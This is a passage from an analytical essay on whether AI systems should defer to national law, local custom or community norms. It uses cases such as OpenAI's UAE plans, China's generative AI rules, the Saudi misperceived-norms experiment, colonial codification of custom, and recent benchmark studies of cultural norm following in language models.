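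The first is a version for the country's government. OpenAI would further train an existing model to make it fluent in the local Arabic dialect. This version might also come with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still unsettled in February.

The second is the global ChatGPT, which OpenAI would continue to offer in the UAE. It would work much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits certain content. In those cases, OpenAI planned to tell users that a restriction applied.

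The global product fits the February policy fairly well. The government version may largely fall outside it, because OpenAI's promises about localization and disclosure cover products it offers directly to consumers, and other customers need not adopt them. Under the published wording, an official using the government version might therefore get a slanted answer without the notice that a shopkeeper using the global version would get. Some commitments still apply to every deployment, including the ban on facilitating persecution or mass surveillance.

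The reported hope for a political line also shows a limit of law as a reference point. A government's preferred view of itself is not a law, so a system that follows only law has no reason to adopt it. This distinction gives some protection in a parliamentary state, where ministers would have to pass a statute in public before the system changed its answers. It gives less in a monarchy where the rulers can make a preference law without winning an election.

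### Unjust and undemocratic law

The argument for deferring to national law depends on who makes the law. Kolt and colleagues tie law's legitimacy to democracies under the rule of law, and even there they describe how lawmaking should ideally work. Democracies can also pass unjust laws. Kazeev and Phan observe that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, and that a legitimate procedure doesn't guarantee a good result.

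A developer could follow only the laws of governments it considers legitimate. But then a private company would be judging the world's governments, and it would have to decide what to tell users living under the ones it rejected. It could instead follow every state's law but refuse a short list of serious wrongs, which is closer to OpenAI's approach. It would then not have to judge governments, but it would obey many unjust laws whose wrongs aren't serious enough to be on the list.

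How OpenAI's rules apply to laws against homosexuality depends on what the law requires of the system. Kazeev and Phan cite a count of 67 countries that criminalize consensual same-sex acts, about a dozen of which allow the death penalty in law or in practice. Suppose a man in one of these countries asks ChatGPT how he and his partner can stay safe. If the authorities asked OpenAI to help identify men like him, the ban on facilitating persecution should rule that out. If the law only prohibits the relationship, it is less clear whether ChatGPT may advise him. Under a strict reading of the rule against violating laws, the advice might count as help with a crime, but OpenAI also promises users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

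A presumption in favour of law works better in this case than an absolute rule. The threat of prison or execution for a private relationship is about as strong a reason as there could be for departing from a law, so the presumption should give way, at least enough for the model to answer the man's question. A developer that operates in the country may still face penalties if its model answers, so it may not adopt this reading of the presumption, even though it is morally better.

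### Laws that few people obey

Some laws are formally in force, but most people don't follow them. Kazeev and Phan draw on the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in many countries. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, the use of personal connections. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Richer countries have similar problems. Kazeev and Phan also cite a European Commission survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services.

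A ban on bribery that few people obey is hardly a norm in the strict sense, because people do not expect one another to follow it. A system that defers by default to actual practice might help a user word an offer to an official, while one that defers to law would refuse. Kazeev and Phan side with the law here because, they argue, most lawbreaking is self-interested and shifts burdens onto others, as when an official sells a permit to the highest bidder and an honest applicant loses. They add that paying a bribe is often a reasonable response to bad institutions, but that a system that helped people do it would make those institutions harder to change.

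Their argument works less well for unpopular or obsolete laws that people can break without harming anyone. They value the rule of law because it is predictable, with officials enforcing the same rules for everyone. A statute that the police ignore for years and then use against a journalist lacks this predictability. If an AI system with many millions of users refuses to help anyone break such a statute, it may enforce the statute more consistently than any police force ever has. That would greatly change how people live, without any legislature having voted for it. A system with a conservative purpose should therefore be wary of assuming that every statute describes the status quo.

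Many families in Rajasthan get around the law on equal inheritance, as they do the laws on bribery, and they do so at the sister's expense. But it is legal for a sister to give her share away, while buying a permit from an official is always illegal. Widespread evasion is therefore a poor reason for the agent to stop using the law as its reference point in her case, but it is a reason to check that her consent is real.

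### Several laws in one country

National law can also include more than one rule on the same question. The 2005 Act covers Hindu families in India, while under Islamic rules a daughter generally inherits half as much as a son. The Hindu Succession Act doesn't apply to members of India's Scheduled Tribes, such as the Santhal, unless the central government directs otherwise, so their own customs may determine what a daughter inherits.

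The agent can't tell from geolocation which of these rules applies, because the families may live on the same street. It could guess from the brother's surname, but the guess might be wrong, and many people would object to software that sorts them by religion. It could assume that the law of the largest group applies, as the World Bank does in its data. That convention is reasonable in an index of countries, but it would give a Muslim family in Jodhpur the wrong draft. Asking about religion is better, but the answer may not be enough. If a Muslim couple married under India's civil marriage law, the general law of succession governs their estate, whatever their children say about their religion.

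Personal law also weakens the contrast between law and custom. When the Jharkhand court asked for solid proof of a Santhal custom against daughters, it was applying national law, which directed it to the custom. In such cases, an agent that followed Indian law would have to investigate what the Santhal practise and regard as binding. National law adds a standard of proof, which protects daughters from a brother's unproven claim about the custom, but the community supplies the content of the rule.

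### Laws that remove speech and laws that compel it

A law can also regulate what the system tells people. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require the system to omit something from laws that require it to say something false. An example of the first is the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have certain information about themselves removed from search results. Kazeev and Phan count the resulting gaps as a kind of dishonesty, since their definition of honesty rules out strategically incomplete answers. But they expect AI companies to comply rather than leave the European market over such a rule.

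Under one proposal, the developer complies with the law as honestly as possible. It adopts the narrowest reading of the law that it can legally defend and flags each affected answer. If the law forbids such notices, as a gag order might, the developer instead publishes a general description of the legal limits that apply in that country.

A hypothetical in Albergotti's article shows why the narrow reading matters. If a country banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user who asked about gay rights might see a message that the request violates the law. Yet a ban on promotion need not cover a factual question, so ChatGPT might be able to answer it under a narrow reading. The message could also frighten the user by overstating what the law forbids. A notice that OpenAI has withheld some content because of a particular law would be more accurate.

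Forcing a model to assert something false is worse because the user receives the falsehood as if it were the model's honest answer. Kazeev and Phan first propose that the model decline to discuss the topic, which replaces a false assertion with an omission. That works only if the law permits silence, and they say that some governments require models to endorse particular claims, though they don't name any.

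China's rules show how a state can limit an AI's option to stay silent without prescribing specific statements. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Those who provide or use these services must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They must also not generate prohibited content, such as incitement to subvert state power. An earlier draft would have required the generated content itself to reflect the values.

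In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document with tests for AI providers, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider keeps at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The provider also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so one that refused every question about China's politics would fail. The model's answers also have to pass checks for content that violates the core socialist values.

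These requirements don't fit neatly on either side of Kazeev and Phan's line. "Patriotism is a virtue" is a value judgement, so a model that endorses it on command has not necessarily made a false factual claim. But a user who wanted the model's own assessment has been misled about why it gave that answer. A history of a country can also mislead by leaving out every famine, even if every sentence in it is true. The number and choice of omissions matter, as does whether the law compels a statement.

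OpenAI's promise to identify added information suggests another remedy. A model could give the required statement and label it as required by law, so that the user reads it as the government's claim. This would work for a mandatory notice, but a government that wants people to believe the statement has a strong reason to ban the label.

When the law bans both silence and the label, Kazeev and Phan see only two options for the developer, obeying or leaving the market. They note that companies have done each but offer no rule for choosing. The arguments for moral conservatism help somewhat, because they concern how people should act. A legislature can have the authority to decide how siblings divide a farm, but not whether a statement is true. A developer can therefore presume in favour of a country's law on conduct without accepting its government's version of the facts. That presumption gives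 the developer no reason to obey a law that compels falsehood, though it might still obey so that it can stay and meet its users' other needs. If it leaves, those users will have to rely on systems whose developers obeyed.

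## Local custom as the reference point

Where national law leaves a question open, local custom is the obvious next place to look, and the argument from long use favours it. But custom, unlike law, is not published in an official gazette, so outsiders have to find out what it is, and what they then say or do may change it.

### What makes a custom exist

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives a definition that researchers can test. A rule is a social norm in a population, for a given kind of situation, if enough people there meet two conditions:

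- they know that the rule exists and applies to that kind of situation;
- they prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it.

Some people also need to believe that others may punish them for breaking the rule. Beliefs about what others do are empirical expectations, and beliefs about what others think one ought to do are normative expectations. A rule is a social norm only if people's preference for following it depends on both. A man who brushes his teeth every morning would do so whatever his neighbours did, so his habit is not a social norm, even if many people share it.

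To find out whether *haq tyag* is a norm in a particular village, a researcher would have to ask women there whether they would still sign away their land if they learned that most sisters kept theirs, or that nobody would think worse of them for refusing.

An outsider who only watches people can easily misjudge their norms. If nobody in a village does something, the villagers may forbid it, or they may not want to do it. People can also act to avoid an obligation that a norm would create. In the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's disputed account, the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would have to repay. A visitor who saw so little mutual help might conclude that the Ik had no norm of returning favours, although that norm explains why they worked at night.

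People can keep up a norm that most of them dislike. Bicchieri's example is a community where many women find the veil unpleasant and don't believe anyone ought to wear it. Each woman sees the others veiled, takes this as a sign of religious conviction, and keeps quiet about her own doubts. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It also occurs without religion or much fear of punishment. When a researcher interviewed landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

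### What Saudi husbands believed about one another

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured such a gap in Saudi Arabia and then tried to close it. In October 2017, they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. They answered anonymously on their phones whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many of the others had agreed, and the closest guess won a gift card. Of the men, 87% had agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% guessed too low.

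The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, the researchers ran a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. Some saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with, which hid their view of any single statement. The researchers compared responses to lists with and without the statement about women and estimated support at 80%, close to the 82% they found by asking directly.

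Back in the hotel, a randomly chosen half of the men saw a chart of the answers from their own session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, the survey company called the men again.

| Outcome | Men who did not see the chart | Men who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
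| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for wives who had a job. The extra sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low, as expected if the chart worked by correcting their beliefs. However, the experiment was too small to establish that these men responded differently from the others. The later results are based on husbands' reports and cover about three quarters of the husbands.

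Bursztyn and colleagues also told some women directly about men's opinions. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between a day of telephone interviewing at home and a day of interviewing in shopping malls for 20% more pay. About 33% of the women who learned that 82% of young husbands supported women's work chose the malls, compared with 18% of those who weren't told what men thought.

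The misperception probably lasted because people did not talk about the subject. In another national survey, many men said they rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives, and those men misjudged other people's views far more than men who discussed it often.

These figures describe young men in 2017 and 2018, and Saudi women have entered paid work in large numbers since. A man who thinks women should be allowed to work may still prefer that his own wife stay at home. But the study is strong evidence that neighbours can misread one another on a matter that affects their daily lives, and an outsider who asked them about the local norm would have heard their mistaken belief stated as fact.

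### Preserving what people approve or what they think others approve

Suppose a husband in Riyadh had asked an AI system in 2017 what people would think if his wife took a job in a mall. A system trying to preserve the perceived norm, meaning what men believed other men approved of, would warn him that many people disapprove. A system trying to preserve the endorsed norm, meaning what men privately approved of, would tell him that about four in five young husbands think women should be allowed to work. Both systems could claim to be preserving the existing norm, but the experiment suggests that the second answer would lead some wives to apply for jobs, while the first would help keep them at home.

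The two norms were not exact opposites, since the average man in the hotel guessed that most of the others agreed with him. But men who never saw the chart later guessed that only 44% of their neighbours agreed. A norm without majority support can still deter a man if he fears gossip from the third of his neighbours who he thinks would object.

The arguments for moral conservatism mostly favour the endorsed norm. Wide agreement is evidence only if people actually agree. The argument from long use depends on people noticing when a norm works badly and adjusting it, which they can hardly do if each thinks he is nearly alone in objecting. Shared expectations are some reason to preserve the perceived norm, because a couple has to live among neighbours who may react badly, but this reason is weak if the couple is wrong about the neighbours.

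However, accurate information doesn't always favour reform. If most people in a Rajasthani village do approve of *haq tyag*, telling a sister so would make it harder for her to refuse. Accurate information can also weaken a useful norm. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private conduct may collapse quickly once people learn how many others break them. The Saudi researchers polled men about a rule that restricts women, so even their "endorsed norm" leaves out the wives' opinion.

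A system that has a good survey therefore affects the norm however it answers the husband, because leaving out the figure helps a false belief survive. It should give him the figure, since a presumption in favour of a rule of conduct does not justify misleading people about who supports it. For most customs, though, no such survey exists, and an outsider has to rely on texts and on whoever is willing to talk.

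### Hastings's plan for Bengal

Warren Hastings governed Bengal on evidence of that kind. The East India Company, a private British trading company, gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and put Hastings in charge in 1772. Many people in Britain thought that India had no law beyond the will of its despots, and some wanted Parliament to fill the gap with English law. Cohn's *Law and the Colonial State in India* describes how Hastings lobbied against this, arguing that English law was too technical for Bengal, where an "ancient constitution" was still largely intact.

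The Bengal government adopted Warren Hastings's Judicial Plan on 21 August 1772. *The creation of Anglo-Hindu law* (2012) treats that date as the beginning of a new body of law. In civil cases, courts would apply Hindu law to Hindus and Muslim law to Muslims. Primelegal's *Warren Hastings ‘Judicial Plan’* (2023) quotes a clause stating that the Hindu legal texts "shall be invariably adhered to" in suits over inheritance, marriage, caste and religious usage. A British official in each district, the collector, established the facts. A pandit, a scholar of Hindu law, or a maulavi, a scholar of Muslim law, then told him which rule applied.

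British judges wanted a text they could read themselves, so Hastings persuaded eleven pandits to compile one in Sanskrit. Because no European in Calcutta knew Sanskrit, a Bengali Muslim talked through the passages in Bengali with one of the pandits and wrote them down in Persian. Nathaniel Halhed, a young Company official, then translated the Persian into English. J. D. M. Derrett thinks the pandits worked through a list of topics from Hastings, in an order unlike that of the traditional texts, but Rosane Rocher considers the Sanskrit original a traditional compilation and thinks the English version misrepresents it. On either account, the English version was a poor guide to the law the judges intended to preserve.

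Sir William Jones, who became a judge in Calcutta in 1783, suspected the pandits of making up law to suit whoever paid them, so he began a larger digest from what he took to be the oldest and purest sources. Cohn points out that Jones had trained in English common law, which judges adapt as a people's habits change, yet he assumed that Hindu usages had stayed the same since time immemorial. When two pandits read a text differently, he blamed ignorance or corruption, though it might have been ordinary legal disagreement. His successor, H. T. Colebrooke, knew that Hindu scholars had their own methods for reconciling texts of equal authority.

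Hastings's greater mistake was to look for custom in books. Robert Orme, a historian who served the Company, had reported that every province contained fifty sects of Hindus, each with its own observances. In land disputes, remembered tradition and local usage carried as much authority as any written code. A family that had always divided its fields in its own way could now come before a judge with a book of rules from Sanskrit texts. The plan also sorted people into Hindus and Muslims, so officials later needed separate rules for Armenians, Portuguese Christians and others who were neither.

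Even so, the realistic alternative in 1772 was English law, which would have changed far more. Hastings's plan kept English inheritance rules out of Bengali families and gave local scholars a role in the courts. His example shows how much an outsider can alter a society's norms even when he sincerely wants to keep them.

### Customary law in colonial Africa

In much of colonial Africa, officials had no ancient legal texts to translate, so they wrote down what people told them. In *Black Man's Burden* (1984), the historian Terence Ranger argues that the officials turned flexible custom into "hard prescription". He thinks they invented the most when they believed they were respecting age-old African ways. Much of what they called customary law, land rights and political structure came into being as they codified it.

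One of Ranger's examples is the tribe. Administrators in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, believed that every African belonged to one tribe, with its own language, social system and established law. According to Ranger, most Africans in the nineteenth century had moved between identities, as members of a cult at one moment and of a clan or a professional guild at another. So an official who asked for "the custom of the tribe" was asking about a group that his own government had partly created.

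Colonial governments also depended on chiefs, headmen and elders to run the countryside, and usually learned what the custom was from these same men. In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), the legal historian Martin Chanock found that wage labour and migration in what are now Malawi and Zambia had loosened older men's control over women and younger men. The older men then presented stricter rules to the colonial courts as ancient custom, and the courts helped enforce them. Marcia Wright's research, which Ranger cites, fits this account. In the late nineteenth century, women near Lake Tanganyika kept losing the security that marriage and kin were supposed to give them. The belief that custom gave everyone a fixed and protected place came later, on terms that the colonial authorities dictated.

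The word "invention" can be taken too far. The elders Chanock describes had their own interests and did much of the inventing, and Ranger later came to think the term gave colonial officials too much credit. Some officials in Kenya also saw the danger and opposed anything that would fix custom in its current form, because it was changing so quickly.

The effects outlasted colonial rule. Diala, who examined 26 African constitutions, argues that colonial rule gave indigenous law the "rule-minded character" of imperial law and contributed to its second-class status in those constitutions. Ranger warned that when Africans rejected British culture after independence, the "native custom" they turned to might also be colonial.

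Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm's origin doesn't matter. If villagers today expect one another to follow a rule that an elder invented for a magistrate in 1920, the rule is a norm. A simple presumption in favour of existing norms would protect it, but the argument from long use would give it little support, because the rule is newer than it appears and the people it restricted had no part in shaping it.

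### Burke against "geographical morality"

Hastings later used Indian custom to defend his own conduct. In 1774 he had told the Lord Chief Justice that it was wrong to think India had no law but the arbitrary will of its rulers. In the 1780s, when the House of Commons impeached him for extortion, bribery and other abuses, he defended his treatment of the raja of Benares by saying that Indian sovereignty had always meant arbitrary power. He wrote that Asia's history was "nothing more than precedents to prove the invariable exercise of arbitrary power".

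Edmund Burke led the prosecution. In a February 1788 speech (*Burke's Writings and Speeches, Volume the Ninth*), he accused Hastings of a "geographical morality" in which people's duties depend on their latitude and longitude. He argued that extortion and bribery are the same wrongs in Asia as in England. But he also thought a British governor should rule "on British principles, not by British forms", and he praised an earlier settlement that had left the Mughal emperor and the ruler of Bengal their titles and much of their dignity.

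Burke also argued that Hastings was wrong about Asian norms. He said that Islamic law binds rulers as well as subjects, and that even the Ottoman sultan could not take a subject's life or property without a legal ruling. Hastings had said that he knew the constitution of Asia "only from its practice". Burke replied that Hastings had mistaken the crimes of usurpers and robbers for the law of the country, and invited him to name any Muslim, Tartar or Hindu law that would justify what he had done.

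A long record of rulers who extorted money doesn't show that their subjects accepted extortion as a norm. Burke was equally sceptical of the testimonials that Indian princes had signed for Hastings. He argued that people in a governor's power will thank him for whatever he leaves them, so their thanks may be evidence of fear. The same caution applies to a sister's signature when she depends on her brothers' goodwill.

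But Burke was prosecuting Hastings, whom the House of Lords acquitted in 1795, and he chose evidence that suited his case. He answered Hastings's examples of the worst rulers in Asia with its noblest legal texts, which do not show how far people expected a sultan to obey them. He also did not rely on Asian norms alone, saying that if people in Asia had not known these principles, England would have sent governors to teach them. Against Hastings he appealed to an "immutable" law above all human institutions, though two years later, in his *Reflections*, he defended English liberties without appealing to any more general right. A presumption in favour of local institutions can be combined with limits that hold everywhere, but local custom cannot supply those limits.

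### What carries over to an AI model

AI researchers also write customs down. Cheng and colleagues tested models using a list of norms. According to the list, guests in Sudan should arrive no more than ten minutes early or five to ten minutes late, and people in Chile may come slightly late to social gatherings but should be on time for business. The researchers used countries as a practical stand-in for cultures but noted that a smaller group might suit some tests better. The list also includes a rule that people in Singapore "must always" address the eldest in a household politely, which the researchers classed as a description of practice. A reader can't tell from the rule whether most Singaporeans do this, approve of it, or only think that others approve.

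A list like this does little harm as a research tool, but if developers trained models to score well on it, it would affect what people everywhere hear about Sudan. Any Sudanese who disagreed with the list would be treated as mistaken, as Jones's pandits were when they differed.

Two problems from the colonial cases also apply to AI. The first is unrepresentative witnesses, since an AI agent in Rajasthan gets its account of a custom from the brother who typed the request, much as collectors got theirs from pandits and elders. The second is outdated accounts, which a model can repeat long after people have changed the custom.

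Repetition may have a larger effect than it did in Bengal. A norm consists partly of beliefs about other people, so a source that millions consult about other people can help create the norm it describes. In Riyadh, a single chart shifted men's beliefs about their neighbours for months. The chart was accurate, but an inaccurate one might have worked as well if people had trusted it. If every family in Rajasthan heard from a model that sisters customarily sign, each sister would have another reason to think she would be alone in refusing.

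The comparison fails in some important ways. Courts backed a collector's decisions, while a user can ignore a chatbot. That difference shrinks when an AI agent drafts the deed itself or a land office relies on its advice. Developers can also correct a model much faster than the Company corrected its law; the Company's courts used the pandits' code until the early nineteenth century. And the sister can ask the same model her own question, whereas few women in colonial Malawi could give the magistrate an account of custom that differed from the elders' account.

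A developer can use these advantages by having the model's description of a custom include which group follows it, who reported it and when somebody last checked. The model can rely on custom fairly freely for punctuality and table manners, where a mistake does little harm. Before the model acts on a custom that takes property from someone outside the conversation, the developer should require better evidence than the word of the person who gains, as the Jharkhand court did with the Santhal.

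In the family settlement, the agent should therefore not draft the waiver until the sister has answered for herself, preferably away from her brothers. Her answer may still be hard to interpret. She might sincerely want to sign, but only because she believes that every other sister signs and that the village expects it. If the agent has reliable information about what other women in the district do and think, it should tell her before she decides, even though enough conversations like that could change the custom.

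## The norms of the user's own community

Most people follow not only the customs of the place where they live but also the rules of a workplace, a congregation, a profession or an online forum. A developer could therefore have the system follow the norms of whatever setting it is working in, rather than the custom of a place. It would follow hospital norms in a hospital and a family's norms in that family's group chat. One clear advantage over relying on local custom is that the user belongs to the community and can correct the system on the spot, which people in Hastings's Bengal could rarely do.

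### Norms as patterns of approval and disapproval

The fullest defence of this view is *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind. It defines norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. For example, English speakers answer the phone with "hello" because other people do, though another word would work as well. A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared across much of a society, encourages it or discourages the alternative.

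They define "weight of precedent" with a thought experiment about memory. They imagine someone who responds to a situation with action *a*, then imagine editing a fraction *f* of her relevant memories so that the people in them respond with *a′* instead. Her behaviour is conventional if *a′* becomes steadily more likely as *f* grows, and its probability passes some chosen threshold *r* once *f* is large enough. The smallest such *f* measures the weight of precedent behind the old behaviour. A skill that people copy because it works better than the alternatives does not count as a convention.

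Bicchieri's definition depends on what people expect and prefer, while this one depends on how they react to one another. If relatives reliably shun a sister who keeps her land, signing it away is a norm in this sense, whatever they privately think. A system that learned norms by observing praise and punishment would therefore learn what a community enforces and could miss what most members want.

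Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, apply the account to AI. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt. Communities keep their different norms, and courts, legislatures and habits of compromise stitch them together. A developer would then ask how people who disagree can live together, rather than which values are correct.

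Four design principles follow. A system needs information about its setting, such as the region, people's roles and local holidays. Communities should be able to shape the rules of the systems they use, within limits the wider society sets. The system should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over its behaviour, while the developer of the underlying model keeps basic safety limits in place. A comedy-writing assistant and a technical-support assistant could run on the same model but behave quite differently.

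Such a system will appeal to a moral conservative because it would preserve many local status quos instead of one. Leibo and colleagues also give a reason for caution that resembles the argument from long use. People punish breaches of important and pointless rules in much the same way, so even members can seldom tell which rules cooperation depends on. But this also weakens the case for preserving norms, because if many are arbitrary, the fact that a community enforces one is weak evidence that the norm does any good.

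They answer the charge of relativism by arguing that researchers can rigorously study ways of settling disputes even when the norms in dispute vary. They also regard some widely held procedural norms, and the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, as practical principles that plural societies depend on, not as timeless truths. In the earlier paper, Leibo and colleagues concede that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that under today's norms of appropriateness women do more than their share of thankless office work. A system can use appropriateness in their sense to predict what a community will accept, which is different from what is right.

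The account is least convincing where it treats stability as the main sign of success. Leibo and colleagues list coercion, inertia and the self-interest of powerful people alongside legitimacy as things that can keep a society stable. They do want those who lose out in collective decisions to stay engaged in society. But a family in which the sisters sign quietly every generation could seem to meet both standards, since it has very little open conflict and everyone may still attend the ceremony.

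### Finding the community and its norms

To adapt an answer to a user's community, a system has to infer or ask which community is relevant and retrieve its norms. Suppose a user wants an email that makes a counteroffer in a business negotiation. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) points out that Japanese, Iranian and Italian firms have different norms for how directly to disagree and how much to defer to rank. The paper argues that a system should consider which identities might matter, say which ones it is relying on and why, ask for missing context, and invite correction.

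They also argue that ignoring identity is not neutral. A system that helps assess a child for autism but disregards the child's sex can repeat decades of under-diagnosis by human experts. Several public chatbots they interviewed already did some of what they recommend, such as describing group tendencies as probabilities, but avoided hard trade-offs and applied their principles inconsistently. Such interviews are better evidence of how chatbots talk about identity than of how they treat a user who hasn't raised the subject.

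A system can often ask about the norm directly rather than about the user's identity. "Will your family expect to be consulted?" is more useful than "What is your religion?", and safer in a country where revealing one's religion is dangerous. Questions take time, so the system should ask only when the answer would change its advice.

In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a separate model for the retrieval step. They began with 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For many of these norms, they had an AI model write three scenes, one in which nobody had yet acted, one in which someone followed the norm and one in which someone broke it. They then trained a norm generator to produce the norm from the scene. When a user asks a question, the generator writes the norms that seem to apply, and a second model, which they left unchanged, receives them before it answers.

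On 483 culturally sensitive questions from SafeWorld, the second model mentioned at least one expected norm in 52.4% of its answers without the generator and 76.8% with it. The share of normative statements that matched the expected norms rose from 31.7% to 53.2%. The generator improved all fourteen models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Two people also judged answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system wrote each answer. They found that the generator improved on unaided answers, but an untrained generator with three worked examples in its prompt did about as well as the trained one.

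These scores are higher when an answer mentions the norm, whether or not the user wanted to hear about it. In one of the paper's examples, a person asks about sunscreen and the improved answer adds advice on culturally suitable clothing. A visitor might welcome this, but a woman who has lived there all her life and is tired of the subject might not. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a common practice as an obligation. They want users to be able to contest a norm the system generated and decline advice that relies on it.

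### Knowing a norm and following it

A model that gives bad advice about a community may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have it and fail to use it. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, designed a test that separates the two. They took norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on everyday customs, and wrote 9,261 situations, such as a guest handing over a wrapped present in Indonesia, where hosts usually open gifts later. Three models gave advice in their own words. The prompts varied in whether they named the country and whether they stated the norm, and one version stated the opposite of the true norm. Two other models judged whether the advice fitted the documented norm.

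| What the prompt contained | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| True norm, no country | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

When the prompt named no country, the models scored 22 to 26 percentage points higher on English-speaking countries than on the rest, and their internal states resembled those for prompts that named the United States. Naming the country closed most of that gap. It also gave a stated norm more influence on the models' answers, which helped when the norm was true. When the norm was false, naming the country lowered Llama's score by 10.6 points and Gemma's by 8.6, and made almost no difference to Qwen's.

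Arif and colleagues found that a false norm in the prompt overrode knowledge that Llama and Gemma still had. They looked at questions the models answered correctly when told only the country. Once the prompt included a false norm, Llama got only 25.5% of these right and Gemma 17.6%. When the researchers blocked the models from reading the words of the false norm while they answered, the figures rose to 88.9% and 85.7%.

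The way the prompt presented the norm mattered most. When it attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, all three models gave the right advice less than 8% of the time. When the user expressed some doubt, Qwen's rate rose to 91%. A brother who tells an agent that sisters here always sign, and attaches a page from a village website, would be presenting the norm in the way that most often misled these models. The test covers manners in small open models, so a leading model asked about farmland may do better.

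Training a model to resist false claims about norms is possible but risky. When Arif and colleagues added training examples in which the right answer corrected a false norm, the models gave sound advice 85% to 93% of the time when a user stated a false norm, but their scores fell by roughly five to seven points when the stated norm was true. However, the benchmark counts a norm as false if it contradicts the entry for the whole country. A user who says that hosts open presents at once may be wrong about Indonesia as a whole but right about her own village in Sulawesi. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to resist can dismiss a user who accurately describes a custom of their own community. A better rule might be to accept the user's report as evidence about the user's community, without repeating it as a fact about the country.

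Some models lose the ability to recognize a community's values after fine-tuning. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned models to favor one side of a cultural contrast, such as individual choice over duty to the group, on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. They then measured steerability, meaning how often a model could follow either side when told to. In Llama-3.1, steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and the share of questions on which the model could identify which answer expressed which side fell from 76% to 11%. So most of the failures occurred because the model could no longer tell what the other side would choose, not because it refused to answer that way.

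The damage was smaller when the model wrote freely. When told to argue for the side that training had opposed, Llama scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 afterwards on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced. The damage was also reversible, as a short round of training on recognition questions alone brought both measures back above 90%, although the prompts resembled those in the steering test, which may have helped. The model largely kept its trained default. The experiments were deliberately one-sided, unlike the mixed training that commercial models receive. But Dierking and colleagues give developers reason to think they can set a default, such as equal shares for daughters, and still keep a model that understands families with other norms, provided the developers test for both.

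### Several communities, guesses and flattery

Even a model that knows and follows norms perfectly needs to be told whose norms to follow, and many people belong to several communities whose norms differ. Suppose a nurse in Birmingham, whose parents came from Pakistan, asks how to tell her father that she is moving in with her boyfriend. Her colleagues would find the move unremarkable, people at her father's mosque would object, and her cousins in Lahore may be more relaxed than either parent, since emigrants sometimes keep the customs that were current when they left. If the model chose one community's norms for her, it would settle the question she is trying to work out. It can instead describe how each group is likely to react and let her decide how much each reaction matters.

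A system that does not ask which community a user belongs to will guess, usually from language, name or location. Arabic speakers include Coptic Christians in Cairo, atheists in Beirut and devout Muslims in both cities. A guess that is right for most speakers can still be wrong for most of the people who ask a particular question. Suppose 80% of a language's speakers accept a custom and 20% reject it, and those who reject it are four times as likely to ask a chatbot whether they must follow it. Then half of the people asking reject the custom (0.2 × 4 = 0.8, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). A system that treated everyone who asked as a typical speaker would be wrong about the half with the most at stake.

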